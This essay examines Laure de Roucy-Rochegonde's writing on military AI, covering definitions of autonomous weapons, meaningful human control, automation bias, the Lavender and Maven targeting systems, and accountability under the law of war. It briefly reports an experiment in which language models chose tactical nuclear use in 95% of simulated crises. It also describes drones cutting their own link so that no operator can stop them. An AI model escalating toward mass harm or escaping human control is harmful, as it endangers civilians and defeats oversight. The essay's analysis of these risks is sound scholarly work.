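# Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde on human control and accountability in military AI

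## Her work and what counts as an autonomous weapon

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde is a French political scientist who writes about how armies use artificial intelligence (AI) and whether people keep control of it. Since February 2024 she has directed the Center for Geopolitics of Technology at Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations. She joined Ifri's security studies centre in 2019, according to Ifri's earlier profile of her, or in March 2020, according to the current one, and completed a doctorate in political science while working there. She also teaches the ethics of war and arms control at two Paris universities. Her writings on military AI include a 2020 article on the law of war; *Deus ex machina* (2022), a long study of autonomy in weapon systems; "De l'Ukraine à Gaza" (2024), an article with Amélie Férey; *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a book;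 and *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (September 2026), an article on whether AI changes the nature of war. She signed her work as Laure de Rochegonde up to and including the 2022 study.

An autonomous weapon, in the usual sense, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Diplomats call such weapons LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) in English and SALA in French, and campaigners call them killer robots. States have discussed them for years at the United Nations but have not agreed on a definition. The definition determines which weapons a ban would cover and whether any exist yet. In 2022 de Roucy-Rochegonde adopted a strict definition, which excludes much of what has worried her since then.

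### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the sequence of decisions that ends in an attack. A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot strike without that person's decision, as with a remotely piloted drone. A person is on the loop when the weapon acts alone but that person watches it and can take back control at any moment. People are out of the loop when they keep no control over the weapon.

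De Rochegonde argued that only the last of these should be called "autonomous". She wrote that a weapon is "heteronomous" as long as a human stays in or on the loop. Both terms come from Greek, and a heteronomous being lives by somebody else's law rather than its own. She took the point from a 2018 article by P. Bezombes on French military doctrine.

Her definition matters for intermediate weapons, such as those that find and attack targets under human supervision. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, whose 2013 classification she also reports, called these weapons "supervised autonomous", but de Roucy-Rochegonde does not count them as autonomous. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons as she defines them would not cover any weapon that a human could still switch off.

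The etymology is also less sound than it looks. She concedes that no machine makes its own laws or sets its own mission, and that every function follows a specification that people wrote. By that reasoning, a weapon with nobody in or on the loop is heteronomous too, since it follows its programmers' rules to the end. Her third category differs from the other two in whether anyone can still intervene, and "heteronomous" is a confusing name for that difference.

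She offers a second test, from robotics. A vehicle that drives itself from one point to another is automated, and it becomes autonomous when it can get round an obstacle and choose a new route. This test concerns how well a machine handles unexpected situations, so a weapon could pass it even if a soldier approved every shot. French doctrine avoids the conflict between the two tests by grading the automation of navigation, observation, aiming and the decision to fire separately.

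### Berthier's six levels

A finer scale comes from Thierry Berthier, a researcher at the Saint-Cyr military academy's research centre, whose table de Rochegonde reproduces. In outline, with the matching loop positions added:

| Level | What the machine does | What the human does | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Sends back sensor data and obeys commands | Drives, finds the target and fires, all remotely | In |
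| L1 | Copies the operator: follows, aims at the same target, fires only if the operator fires | Moves, aims and fires | In |
| L2 | Picks a path, detects objects, suggests possible targets | Gives the route, chooses the targets, authorises fire | In |
| L3 | Moves by itself, recognises objects, proposes a target | Only authorises fire | In |
| L4 | Selects a target and fires | Can switch the system off and retake control | On |
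| L5 | Selects a target and fires | Cannot retake control | Out |

One example of L1 is the Russian Marker, a small tracked vehicle that follows an infantryman and shoots at whatever the infantryman shoots at.

The last three levels matter most for control. Up to L2, a person still picks the target. At L3, the machine finds, recognises and proposes the target, and the operator only has to permit the shot. De Roucy-Rochegonde's definition nevertheless puts L3 in the same very wide class as L0, where a person does everything by remote control.

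At L4 the weapon no longer needs human permission to attack, and a human can only intervene to stop it. At L5 no one can stop it short of destroying the machine. Berthier gives L4 and L5 the same movement, sensors and target recognition, so they differ only in whether a human can call off the attack. Calling off a distant drone's attack requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam. De Rochegonde cited the war in Ukraine in 2014 as proof of how easily jamming defeats remotely piloted drones, and listed the ability to carry on after losing the link among the main attractions of autonomy. A jammed L4 weapon is therefore an L5 weapon for as long as the jamming lasts, so it can cross her line between "on" and "out of" the loop in mid-flight without anyone deciding that it should.

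Berthier judged in 2019 that most armies, and some armed groups, had already mastered the first three levels. The higher levels existed as research demonstrators, except possibly for munitions that recognise their own targets.

### Three hard cases

*Deus ex machina* opens with a case that is easy to classify under the strict definition. In November 2020, news media around the world reported that an Israeli "killer robot" had assassinated Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist they described as the father of Iran's nuclear programme. The *New York Times* later found that a human operator had fired the machine gun remotely. AI helped aim it by correcting for the delay in the video link, the car's speed and the gun's recoil. Because a person chose the victim and fired, the weapon belongs near the bottom of Berthier's scale.

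The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin built and South Korea placed along the demilitarised zone with North Korea, is harder to classify. De Roucy-Rochegonde says it can spot targets and open fire by itself, but she classes it as highly automated rather than autonomous because nobody has ever used it that way, it cannot move, and it cannot adapt to new surroundings. Only the first reason concerns control over killing, since a fixed gun can shoot a person without anyone's approval as well as a mobile one can. If a soldier must approve each shot, the SGR-A1 sits at L3; if its owners enable automatic fire, it sits at L4 or L5. The level depends on how people use the weapon, so a definition based on hardware cannot determine it.

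Discussing the tank that France and Germany hope to field around 2040, she suggests that "totally automated" turrets like the SGR-A1 could usefully eliminate any intruder within a security radius, provided that the troops know the area well enough to avoid having non-combatants there. The word "automated" makes this proposal sound milder than it is, because a turret used like that selects and kills people with no further human decision. Most people would call it an autonomous weapon, and it would also count as one under the loop test if nobody could switch it off.

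The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition, a drone that searches an area for a target and destroys it by crashing into it. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used such weapons against retreating fighters the year before, and that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say whether such an attack had killed anyone, or whether the drones were flying without an operator's guidance at the time. If they were, an out-of-the-loop weapon was used in combat two years before *Deus ex machina* appeared. De Rochegonde wrote that two Russian loitering munitions, the KYB and the Lancet, could engage a target by automatic image recognition, which is most of what L4 requires.

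### Whether such weapons exist

In 2022 de Rochegonde was firm that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist" and would not in the near future, and she thought it unlikely that anyone would build them before 2040. Her reasons were partly technical. Deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, did not recognise objects reliably enough for use in a weapon, armies lacked the data to train it, and researchers could not prove that a program built on it would meet its specification. She also cited the officers she interviewed, who insisted that commanders would always keep the authority to choose and approve targets. She wrote the study under a research contract overseen by the staffs of the three French armed services. Her forecast was less settled than the 2040 date suggests, because she warned in her own summary that lethal autonomous weapons "could soon arrive on the battlefield".

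Four years later, de Roucy-Rochegonde opened her article with two pieces of news from Ukraine. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that his army had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones. In June, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. She treats the two as the same kind of feat, but the first need not have involved autonomy, since people can storm a trench with remote-controlled machines. Only the second, if true, contradicts what she wrote in 2022.

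InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian news item based on reporting by *Ars Technica*, says the test happened once. Quadcopters flew a programmed route to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which onboard AI was to find and attack any target inside a set area. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, reports that ten drones were used near Chasiv Yar and that they cut their own communications link, which would make them L5.

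Nobody seems to have watched the soldiers die. Human-piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of bodies, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is plausible, but on a heavily contested stretch of front something else could have killed them. De Roucy-Rochegonde writes that Kokhanovskyy "revealed" the killings, but "claimed" would be more accurate, since he is the only source and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. He runs a drone company, Aero Center, and she remarks in the same article that "combat proven" has become a selling point for firms working in Ukraine. Mako notes in Small Wars Journal that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, and a Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones.

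A second report, from the other side of the front, has some physical evidence behind it. In August 2026, Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators had recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for running AI, from the wreckage. Its object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable. The code is good evidence that the drone could recognise targets on board, but it does not show by itself that no operator could have called off the attack, which is the difference between L4 and L5.

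So neither report proves that a weapon of her strict kind has killed anyone, though together they make it fairly likely that such weapons are now within reach of both armies. Her 2040 date looks badly wrong. The technical obstacle she relied on was the first to be overcome, as a drone now carries target recognition on a computer that anyone can buy. Jamming drove that change, and her own study mentions it. In the 2026 article she does not return to the forecast or the word "heteronomous". She also uses "autonomous" more freely, for instance to describe the thousands of systems in Replicator, an American programme, without saying whether humans are in, on or out of the loop.

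### What the strict definition leaves out

The most important omission is decision-support software, which ranks or proposes targets but doesn't fire on them. A person approves a target, and an ordinary aircraft or gun carries out the strike. In 2022, de Rochegonde noted that decision aids and intelligence systems also contribute to lethal effects, but she set them aside to concentrate on weapons themselves.

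The boundary is hard to defend on her own terms. At L3, a robot finds a target and a human approves or rejects it. The human has the same task when decision-support software finds the target. The only difference is whether the program and the gun are part of the same machine, yet a classification of weapon systems covers only the robot.

By 2026 the second had become central to de Roucy-Rochegonde's work. The cases she discusses at greatest length are Lavender, a program that proposed people for the Israeli army to target in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the campaign against Iran. Both kept a human in the loop, and the 2022 definition would class both as heteronomous, meaning governed by someone else's law. She objects that the human had only seconds to decide.

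## Why a human in the loop may not be in control

De Roucy-Rochegonde's central claim about decision-support software is that a person can approve a strike without really deciding it. Diplomats discuss this problem as "meaningful human control", the demand that people have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to count as deciding it. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. The group began arguing for the idea in 2013.

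### What meaningful human control asks for

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for diplomats written with Article 36, starts from two premises. The first is that a machine that applies force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really control the attack. De Roucy-Rochegonde's argument rests on the same idea as the second premise.

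Roff and Moyes then listed what control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must know what the attack is for, how the technology works and what surroundings it will be used in. Someone must act while that information is still current and be able to intervene in time. Identifiable people must answer for the result.

Advocates of "meaningful human control" deliberately left open how much control was enough. The word "meaningful" mainly signalled that states still had to settle the details, and this vagueness helped the phrase spread. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the phrase with "constructive ambiguity", since governments could support it while meaning different things. In 2018 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons accepted that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but its agreement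 went no further.

States and advocacy groups disagree about what people must control. The advocacy group Article 36 wants control over each individual attack, whereas the Dutch government's approach allowed commanders to exercise it when planning the operation. Writing one rule for all weapons is also hard. A rule strict enough for a drone that targets people in a city would forbid a missile-defense system that has to fire at incoming rockets within seconds, and loosening the rule to allow that system would also allow the drone. Some major military powers, including the United States, opposed negotiating any binding requirement.

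### Time, understanding and refusal

Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2024), in *De l’Ukraine à Gaza*, concluded that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control, and de Roucy-Rochegonde restated the argument in 2026. She argues that a person controls a strike only if they have time to examine the proposed target, can understand why it was proposed and have a real chance to refuse, and that military AI erodes all three conditions.

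The first problem is lack of time, because AI speeds up operations and shortens deadlines. It also multiplies the information that reaches an officer, since every drone, camera and phone intercept adds data. The two authors describe an operator at risk of being overwhelmed by it. As a result, the officer gives each decision less thought.

A "black box" is a system whose route from data to result nobody can explain, including its designers. An operator knows what kinds of intelligence went in, such as satellite images and intercepted calls. In 2024 de Roucy-Rochegonde and her co-author wrote that the operator does not know what those data contain. In 2026 she wrote instead that the operator does not know which elements led the system to pick the target. An army can fix the first problem by letting officers read the data. The second is harder to fix because it comes from the way the software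 works. Officers can still check a target if they have independent evidence about the person, so the black box does the most damage where they have only the program's output.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without examining it properly, keeps operators from refusing what a system proposes. They believe the system makes calculations far beyond their own abilities, so they approve its proposals. In de Roucy-Rochegonde's words, the human is left with a simple right of veto. The officer can stop a strike but has no part in choosing the target. An officer who lacks time or understanding will rarely find a reason to stop it.

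Opacity is less certain to produce excessive trust than the 2024 and 2026 articles suggest. In 2022 de Roucy-Rochegonde thought that soldiers might also distrust an opaque system because they could not follow its reasoning. The later articles don't mention this possibility.

In 2026 she added a slower process called cognitive offloading, in which people get worse at a mental task when a machine takes it over. Her evidence is that regular users of satellite navigation make less use of the hippocampus, the part of the brain that handles spatial memory. Navigation is very different from choosing targets, and she cites no study of targeting officers. The 2022 study warned more concretely that operators who lose their skills may be unable to recognise a malfunction or take back control. Someone who has never built a case for a target from raw intelligence would plausibly be bad at judging one.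 Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise identifies people's over-reliance on military AI, rather than autonomy itself, as the main danger.

She also adds that if two well-equipped powers fought at machine speed, each detection would trigger a response and then a counter-response, and the side that paused to consult a human would be at a disadvantage. Leaders might have only minutes to back down, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to write to each other in 1962. In 2022 she had used the same speed as a reason to give weapons more autonomy, since commanders would need systems that react faster than people can.

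She supports the 2026 scenario with an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who put three language models through 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This is evidence about how language models escalate, but it does not show that a side loses if it consults a human. The argument from rivalry is strong for missile defence, where seconds decide the outcome, but much weaker for choosing whom to bomb from a list, where another hour of checking may put an army at very little disadvantage.

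### Lavender's twenty seconds

De Roucy-Rochegonde's main example is Lavender, an Israeli program that estimated how likely a person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group, partly by comparing their communications with those of known members. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed how it worked in the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024. According to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the program had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officer normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The army knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

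A made-up example shows what these figures imply together. Suppose that Lavender proposes 1,000 people, of whom 100 are errors. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all of them takes about five and a half hours. The number of errors that survive depends on how many the review catches:

| Share of errors caught (illustrative) | Errors rejected | Errors approved | Errors among approved targets, if the review rejects no correct ones |
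|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |

The real catch rate is unknown, but a reviewer who checks only the target's sex cannot tell when the program has wrongly marked a man. If the source's description is accurate, the top row is probably closest to the real rate.

At ten minutes per person, a better review of the 1,000 names would take 20 officers a little over eight hours. Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender's list ran to as many as 37,000 people, which would take the same officers nearly eight weeks of full-time work. The army would have needed many more reviewers or a slower campaign. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde attribute the minimal checks to the pressure to strike fast and hard after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender therefore strongly supports the claim that a hurried review can make approval meaningless, but it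 is weak evidence that AI forces armies to hurry.

The evidence comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers whom Abraham interviewed, according to Common Dreams. The 20-second figure is one officer's account of their own habit. The *Guardian* also published the story, but this was not independent confirmation because, according to Fortune, +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper. Meron Rapoport, an editor at +972's sister site Local Call, said that checks lasted no more than 20 seconds "in some cases". Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde quote this qualification but give the figure without it elsewhere in their article. By 2026 de Roucy-Rochegonde was writing that Lavender left operators only a few tens of seconds, which makes one officer's habit sound like a feature of the system.

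The Israeli army disputes the account. It told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, as The Conversation reports. It later told the *Washington Post* that claims about its AI endangering lives were "off the mark". It said its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a "human-led process" more accurate, according to The Jerusalem Post. Even if Lavender is only a database, officers can approve names from it just as hastily.

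Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also challenge the 20-second figure. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, they write that the reports of seconds-long decisions were "likely incorrect" and, citing the *Washington Post*'s investigation, that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The two accounts are compatible, since officers could have spent 20 seconds on each name after commanders had accepted a level of confidence.

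### What the experiments found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice from AI. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

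People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and these figures measure reliance on AI rather than bias. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. This supports de Roucy-Rochegonde because it suggests that people rely on AI most when they are least able to check it.

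In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of AI a far more common mistake than excessive trust.

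The 45% figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them. That makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice, close to the published count of 1,592. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the person already agreed with the AI. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

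The figures for automation bias also look low because they are calculated over all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time, still well below the public's 18.2%.

These results do not mean that trained officers would catch more than 90% of Lavender's errors. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, while Lavender's reviewers started from a name the program had already chosen. The cadets could also see the wings and tail that identified each aircraft, and they judged ten aircraft rather than hundreds of people. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. Users of a program that is right nine times out of ten may therefore stop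 checking its output.

The study does not show why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and were better at the task in practice, but the statistical model controlled for both. Kahn and colleagues suspect military training explains the difference but did not test this. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

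Accidents in real wars have been linked both to trusting automated systems too much and to trusting them too little. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to errors in automated tracking and identification and partly to crews' established practice of relying on automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite failure in 1988, when the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected the ship's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Automation bias is a danger, but the evidence does not support the 2024 article's claim that military staff simply approve the machine's choices most of the time.

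### Control before the attack

Others argue that people can exercise control earlier, through design, testing and limits on use. In 2018, a guest author on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that because people write a weapon's software, the weapon follows a decision process they defined, unless it malfunctions. Choosing an autonomous weapon then means relying on a human decision made before the attack rather than during it. On this view, control is meaningful if the operation follows the commander's intent and the law, whether or not anyone is in or on the loop.

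This is persuasive for a missile shield, where an engineer's years of testing contribute more than an operator's few seconds, but less so for software that learns from data. One reader of the post objected that nobody can foresee what a machine will learn, and the author replied that developers would have to limit and verify the results in advance. That is difficult because, as de Rochegonde's 2022 study explains, a slight change in circumstances can make a system's behaviour deteriorate abruptly, which engineers call the cliff effect. Tests can miss a change that would have this effect in a war.

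A decision made in advance can also go out of date. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that commanders can decide in advance to attack a known, fixed target, but not a target that a drone comes across hours later, when civilians may have arrived. They propose that a human should normally choose the target, with internationally agreed exceptions. Approving a target chosen by a program would be enough only in limited cases, such as when planners had already picked the target or when no civilians were present. A system that a human only supervises would be acceptable for defence against rockets and shells. If the same rule applied to decision-support software, approving Lavender's names would normally not be enough, however long the review took.

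The argument for early control also leads to a different interpretation of Lavender. If +972's sources are right, then before the reviews began, commanders knew the error rate, accepted it and excused their officers from reading the intelligence. Those commanders, not the software, made the officers' use of judgement optional. De Roucy-Rochegonde is right that the person approving a strike may control very little, but in this case people higher up held much of the control that person lacked.

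### From building trust to warning against it

In 2022 de Rochegonde advised the French armed forces to "give confidence in the machine" to soldiers and the public. She wanted them to make systems accurate, reliable and predictable, and to make it possible for people to reconstruct how a system reached a decision. She took as her example Explainable AI, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 2016. Yet she also wanted the armed forces to define how much risk they would accept in using less well understood AI for some functions.

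Her later articles treat soldiers' trust mainly as a danger. This is a change of emphasis, since the 2022 study already warned that people who do not understand a system may trust it too much, and it called human checks indispensable. Both positions make sense if trust should match a system's reliability. But the study's advice presented trust largely as necessary for soldiers and the public to accept the weapons, and an army that wants acceptance has a reason to encourage more trust than a system deserves.

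In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a reassurance unrelated to its accuracy, although Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Officers may respond the same way when they hear that their army has approved a program.

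Explanations may not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The methods that worked best made users think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently, which an officer can hardly do in 20 seconds.

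## The law of war and who answers for an unlawful strike

Checking a target before an attack is also a legal duty under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and contains the main rules on choosing targets. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its basic targeting rules bind them as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.

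### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Article 48 of the protocol sets out the principle of distinction. Armies must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and attack only military targets. If in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school or a house is not in military use. They therefore have to judge what a person or building is at the time of the attack. A tank is easy to recognise, but a fighter out of uniform can look like a civilian, and part of a military base can become a school.

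The proportionality rule in Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so someone still has to decide how many deaths a given advantage could justify.

Article 57, on precaution, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. They have to judge when they have checked enough and notice when circumstances change.

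In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) in War and Laws of War* (2020), de Rochegonde asked whether killer robots are compatible with this law. She began with a promise by Florence Parly, then the French armed forces minister, that "Terminator will not parade on July 14". She wrote that such weapons did not exist yet, but that advances in AI and robotics were leading to them. She cited the Pentagon's 2012 definition of them as weapons that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This definition is wider than the one she adopted two years later, because it includes weapons that a person could still switch off.

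In 2022 de Rochegonde reported doubts about whether autonomous weapons could comply with the three principles, or with the right to life and human dignity. Her technical objections explain some of these doubts. If deep learning recognises objects unreliably, a weapon built on it will struggle with distinction. The cliff effect makes proper precautions difficult, because users cannot tell when the weapon's behaviour will change.

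Neither objection deals much with proportionality, which would remain a problem even if a machine recognised everything perfectly. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, separates the three principles more clearly. It accepts that a well-designed autonomous weapon could comply with distinction if its programmers limited it to precise strikes on military targets. It considers human judgment indispensable for proportionality, which depends on values rather than numbers. For precaution, it requires the weapon to be predictable and users to be able to intervene. That last condition would rule out weapons at L5 on Berthier's scale, because nobody can call them off.

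### Lavender's data and Israel's doctrine

In 2024, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde applied the principles of distinction and proportionality to Gaza. They argued that the Israeli army had set up Lavender with poor data. One of its criteria was changing phones often, but so did journalists, human rights activists, and displaced people who used whatever phones they could find to call their families. The program marked some people as Hamas members merely because they had the same name as a militant or belonged to the same WhatsApp group.

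Suppose that 300 of 10,000 people are fighters, and that 80% of the fighters but only 2% of the civilians change phones often. A search for people who change phones often would find 240 fighters and 194 civilians. If bombing then drove people from their homes and the share of civilians who change phones often rose to 10%, the same search would find 240 fighters and 970 civilians. Lavender combined several traits and would have done better than this, but an error rate measured before people flee may still be far too low afterwards.

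People chose the traits and the data, so this was a human mistake as well as a limit of the software. A human analyst who relied on phone changes would make the same mistake, though one with time to investigate each person might learn that one of them was a journalist.

On proportionality, the two authors say that AI "rationalised" a targeting doctrine that was already legally suspect because it allowed many civilian deaths. According to the +972 investigation, the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter that Lavender marked, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander. A second program, Where's Daddy?, told officers when a marked person had gone home, so that they could strike the building even though civilians were there.

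If this account is right, the main fault lay in the doctrine. A standing allowance for a whole class of targets is hard to reconcile with Article 51, which requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the advantage expected from the particular attack. The allowance would be just as doubtful if the names had been chosen without AI. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde count the allowance among the errors of Israel's bet on AI, which makes a decision by commanders look like a failure of technology.

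The software still mattered, because an army with a doctrine of bombing junior fighters at home kills few people if it knows few names and addresses. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde's best argument against the software is their conclusion that AI lets armies target more people, faster and more cheaply, "with the appearance of a rational justification" (translated). The commanders set the number of deaths they would accept for each target, and Lavender and Where's Daddy? gave them far more occasions to apply that limit.

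### Could machines obey the law better?

The 2022 study also reports the opposite view. Some writers argue that because people have often broken the law of war themselves, autonomous weapons are acceptable if they make no more mistakes than humans do. De Rochegonde calls this Arkin's test, after the roboticist Ronald Arkin, but in a footnote she defines it as a requirement that the robot's behaviour be indistinguishable from a human's in a given context. The version based on mistakes is the useful one. Under the version in the footnote, a robot that copied soldiers who commit war crimes would pass, while one that never harmed a civilian might fail for being too careful.

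According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven, the American targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old for AI, and recognising an object is only part of judging whether an attack is lawful. Evidence from actual strikes is also discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American experiments with military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, though this does not prove that AI caused the increase.

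Arkin's test also ignores how many targets a system produces. Suppose analysts propose 100 targets and are wrong 16% of the time, while a program proposes 1,000 and is wrong 10% of the time. The program passes the test but produces 100 wrong targets, compared with the analysts' 16. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde worry about this situation, and a lower error rate does not answer their concern.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser goes further than Arkin. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports his argument that armies have a moral duty to use a technology if it reduces the risk to soldiers and complies with the law of war better than people do. The title of the 2010 paper she cites limits this duty to "uninhabited aerial vehicles", which then meant drones that people flew remotely. Extending it to weapons that choose their own targets would require evidence that they comply with the law better than people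 do, and nobody has produced much. The argument works better for software that checks human decisions. If a program could reliably warn officers that a building on their target list had become a school, an army would need a very good reason not to use it.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

When a strike does break the law, someone should answer for it. In 2022 de Rochegonde reported a fear of the campaign group Human Rights Watch that this would be impossible after a crime involving an autonomous weapon. By 2026 she was making a similar argument herself, based on *Killer Robots* (2007) by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. His argument runs roughly as follows:

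1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers of an autonomous weapon cannot fairly answer for its choices. They could not predict them, and an army that knows this accepts the risk when it uses the weapon.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for them either, because the weapon makes the choice and the commander's orders do not settle it.
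4. The weapon cannot answer for them, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is left, so using such weapons is wrong.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A commander who releases a weapon knowing it may attack civilians has chosen to put them at risk, and people can fairly be blamed for recklessness even when they could not predict the exact result. Still, a French report from the École de guerre économique, a business school, agrees that fully autonomous weapons do not fit the law's usual categories of responsibility, which assume an identifiable human decision-maker.

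De Roucy-Rochegonde applies Sparrow's idea to an American strike that hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, in February 2026. She asks whether responsibility for the deaths lies with the operator who authorised the strike, the algorithm that proposed it, the engineer who trained the model or the supplier of the out-of-date data. She writes that the chain of responsibility meets "less a dilution than a void" (translated), because the only "agent" that selected the target cannot be brought before any court.

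Two pages later, however, she describes the human who wages war with AI as someone whose responsibility "is diluted", which is a different problem from a void. If responsibility is diluted, several people each bear a share, and an army can respond by recording who did what and giving each of them clear duties. Better records would not help with a void, because no one identified in them could fairly be blamed. She may mean that the void is legal and the dilution is psychological, since between the two passages she discusses how distance from victims can make killing feel less serious and cites Mary Cummings's argument that acting through a machine creates a "moral buffer". But she does not draw that distinction, and an operator who feels less responsible can be just as responsible in law.

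Sparrow's argument also concerns weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. With decision-support software, an officer approves the strike and could refuse it, so the third premise does not apply as it stands. De Roucy-Rochegonde could reply that an officer with no time or information to judge a target has little more control than Sparrow's commander. That is a good reason not to put all the blame on the officer, but whoever decided to give the officer so little time can still be held responsible.

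The law can apply to that person, because Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who approve it. Under Article 86, commanders are responsible if they had information that should have warned them of a subordinate's breach and did not do what they feasibly could to prevent it. A program is not a subordinate, so this rule does not cover the software's own errors, but it could cover commanders who let their officers approve targets without checking them. Article 91 makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation, even if no guilty individual has been identified.

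Criminal law leaves a gap for mistakes. The protocol's gravest offences require that a person act wilfully, so an officer who honestly believes that a school is a barracks is usually not a war criminal. This gap is older than military AI. According to Lawfare, an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another American strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. The United States called the strikes a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake" and prosecuted nobody for either.

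### The school at Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The Pentagon gave it long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026, and it supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it also helped to choose the weapons. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours of the war.

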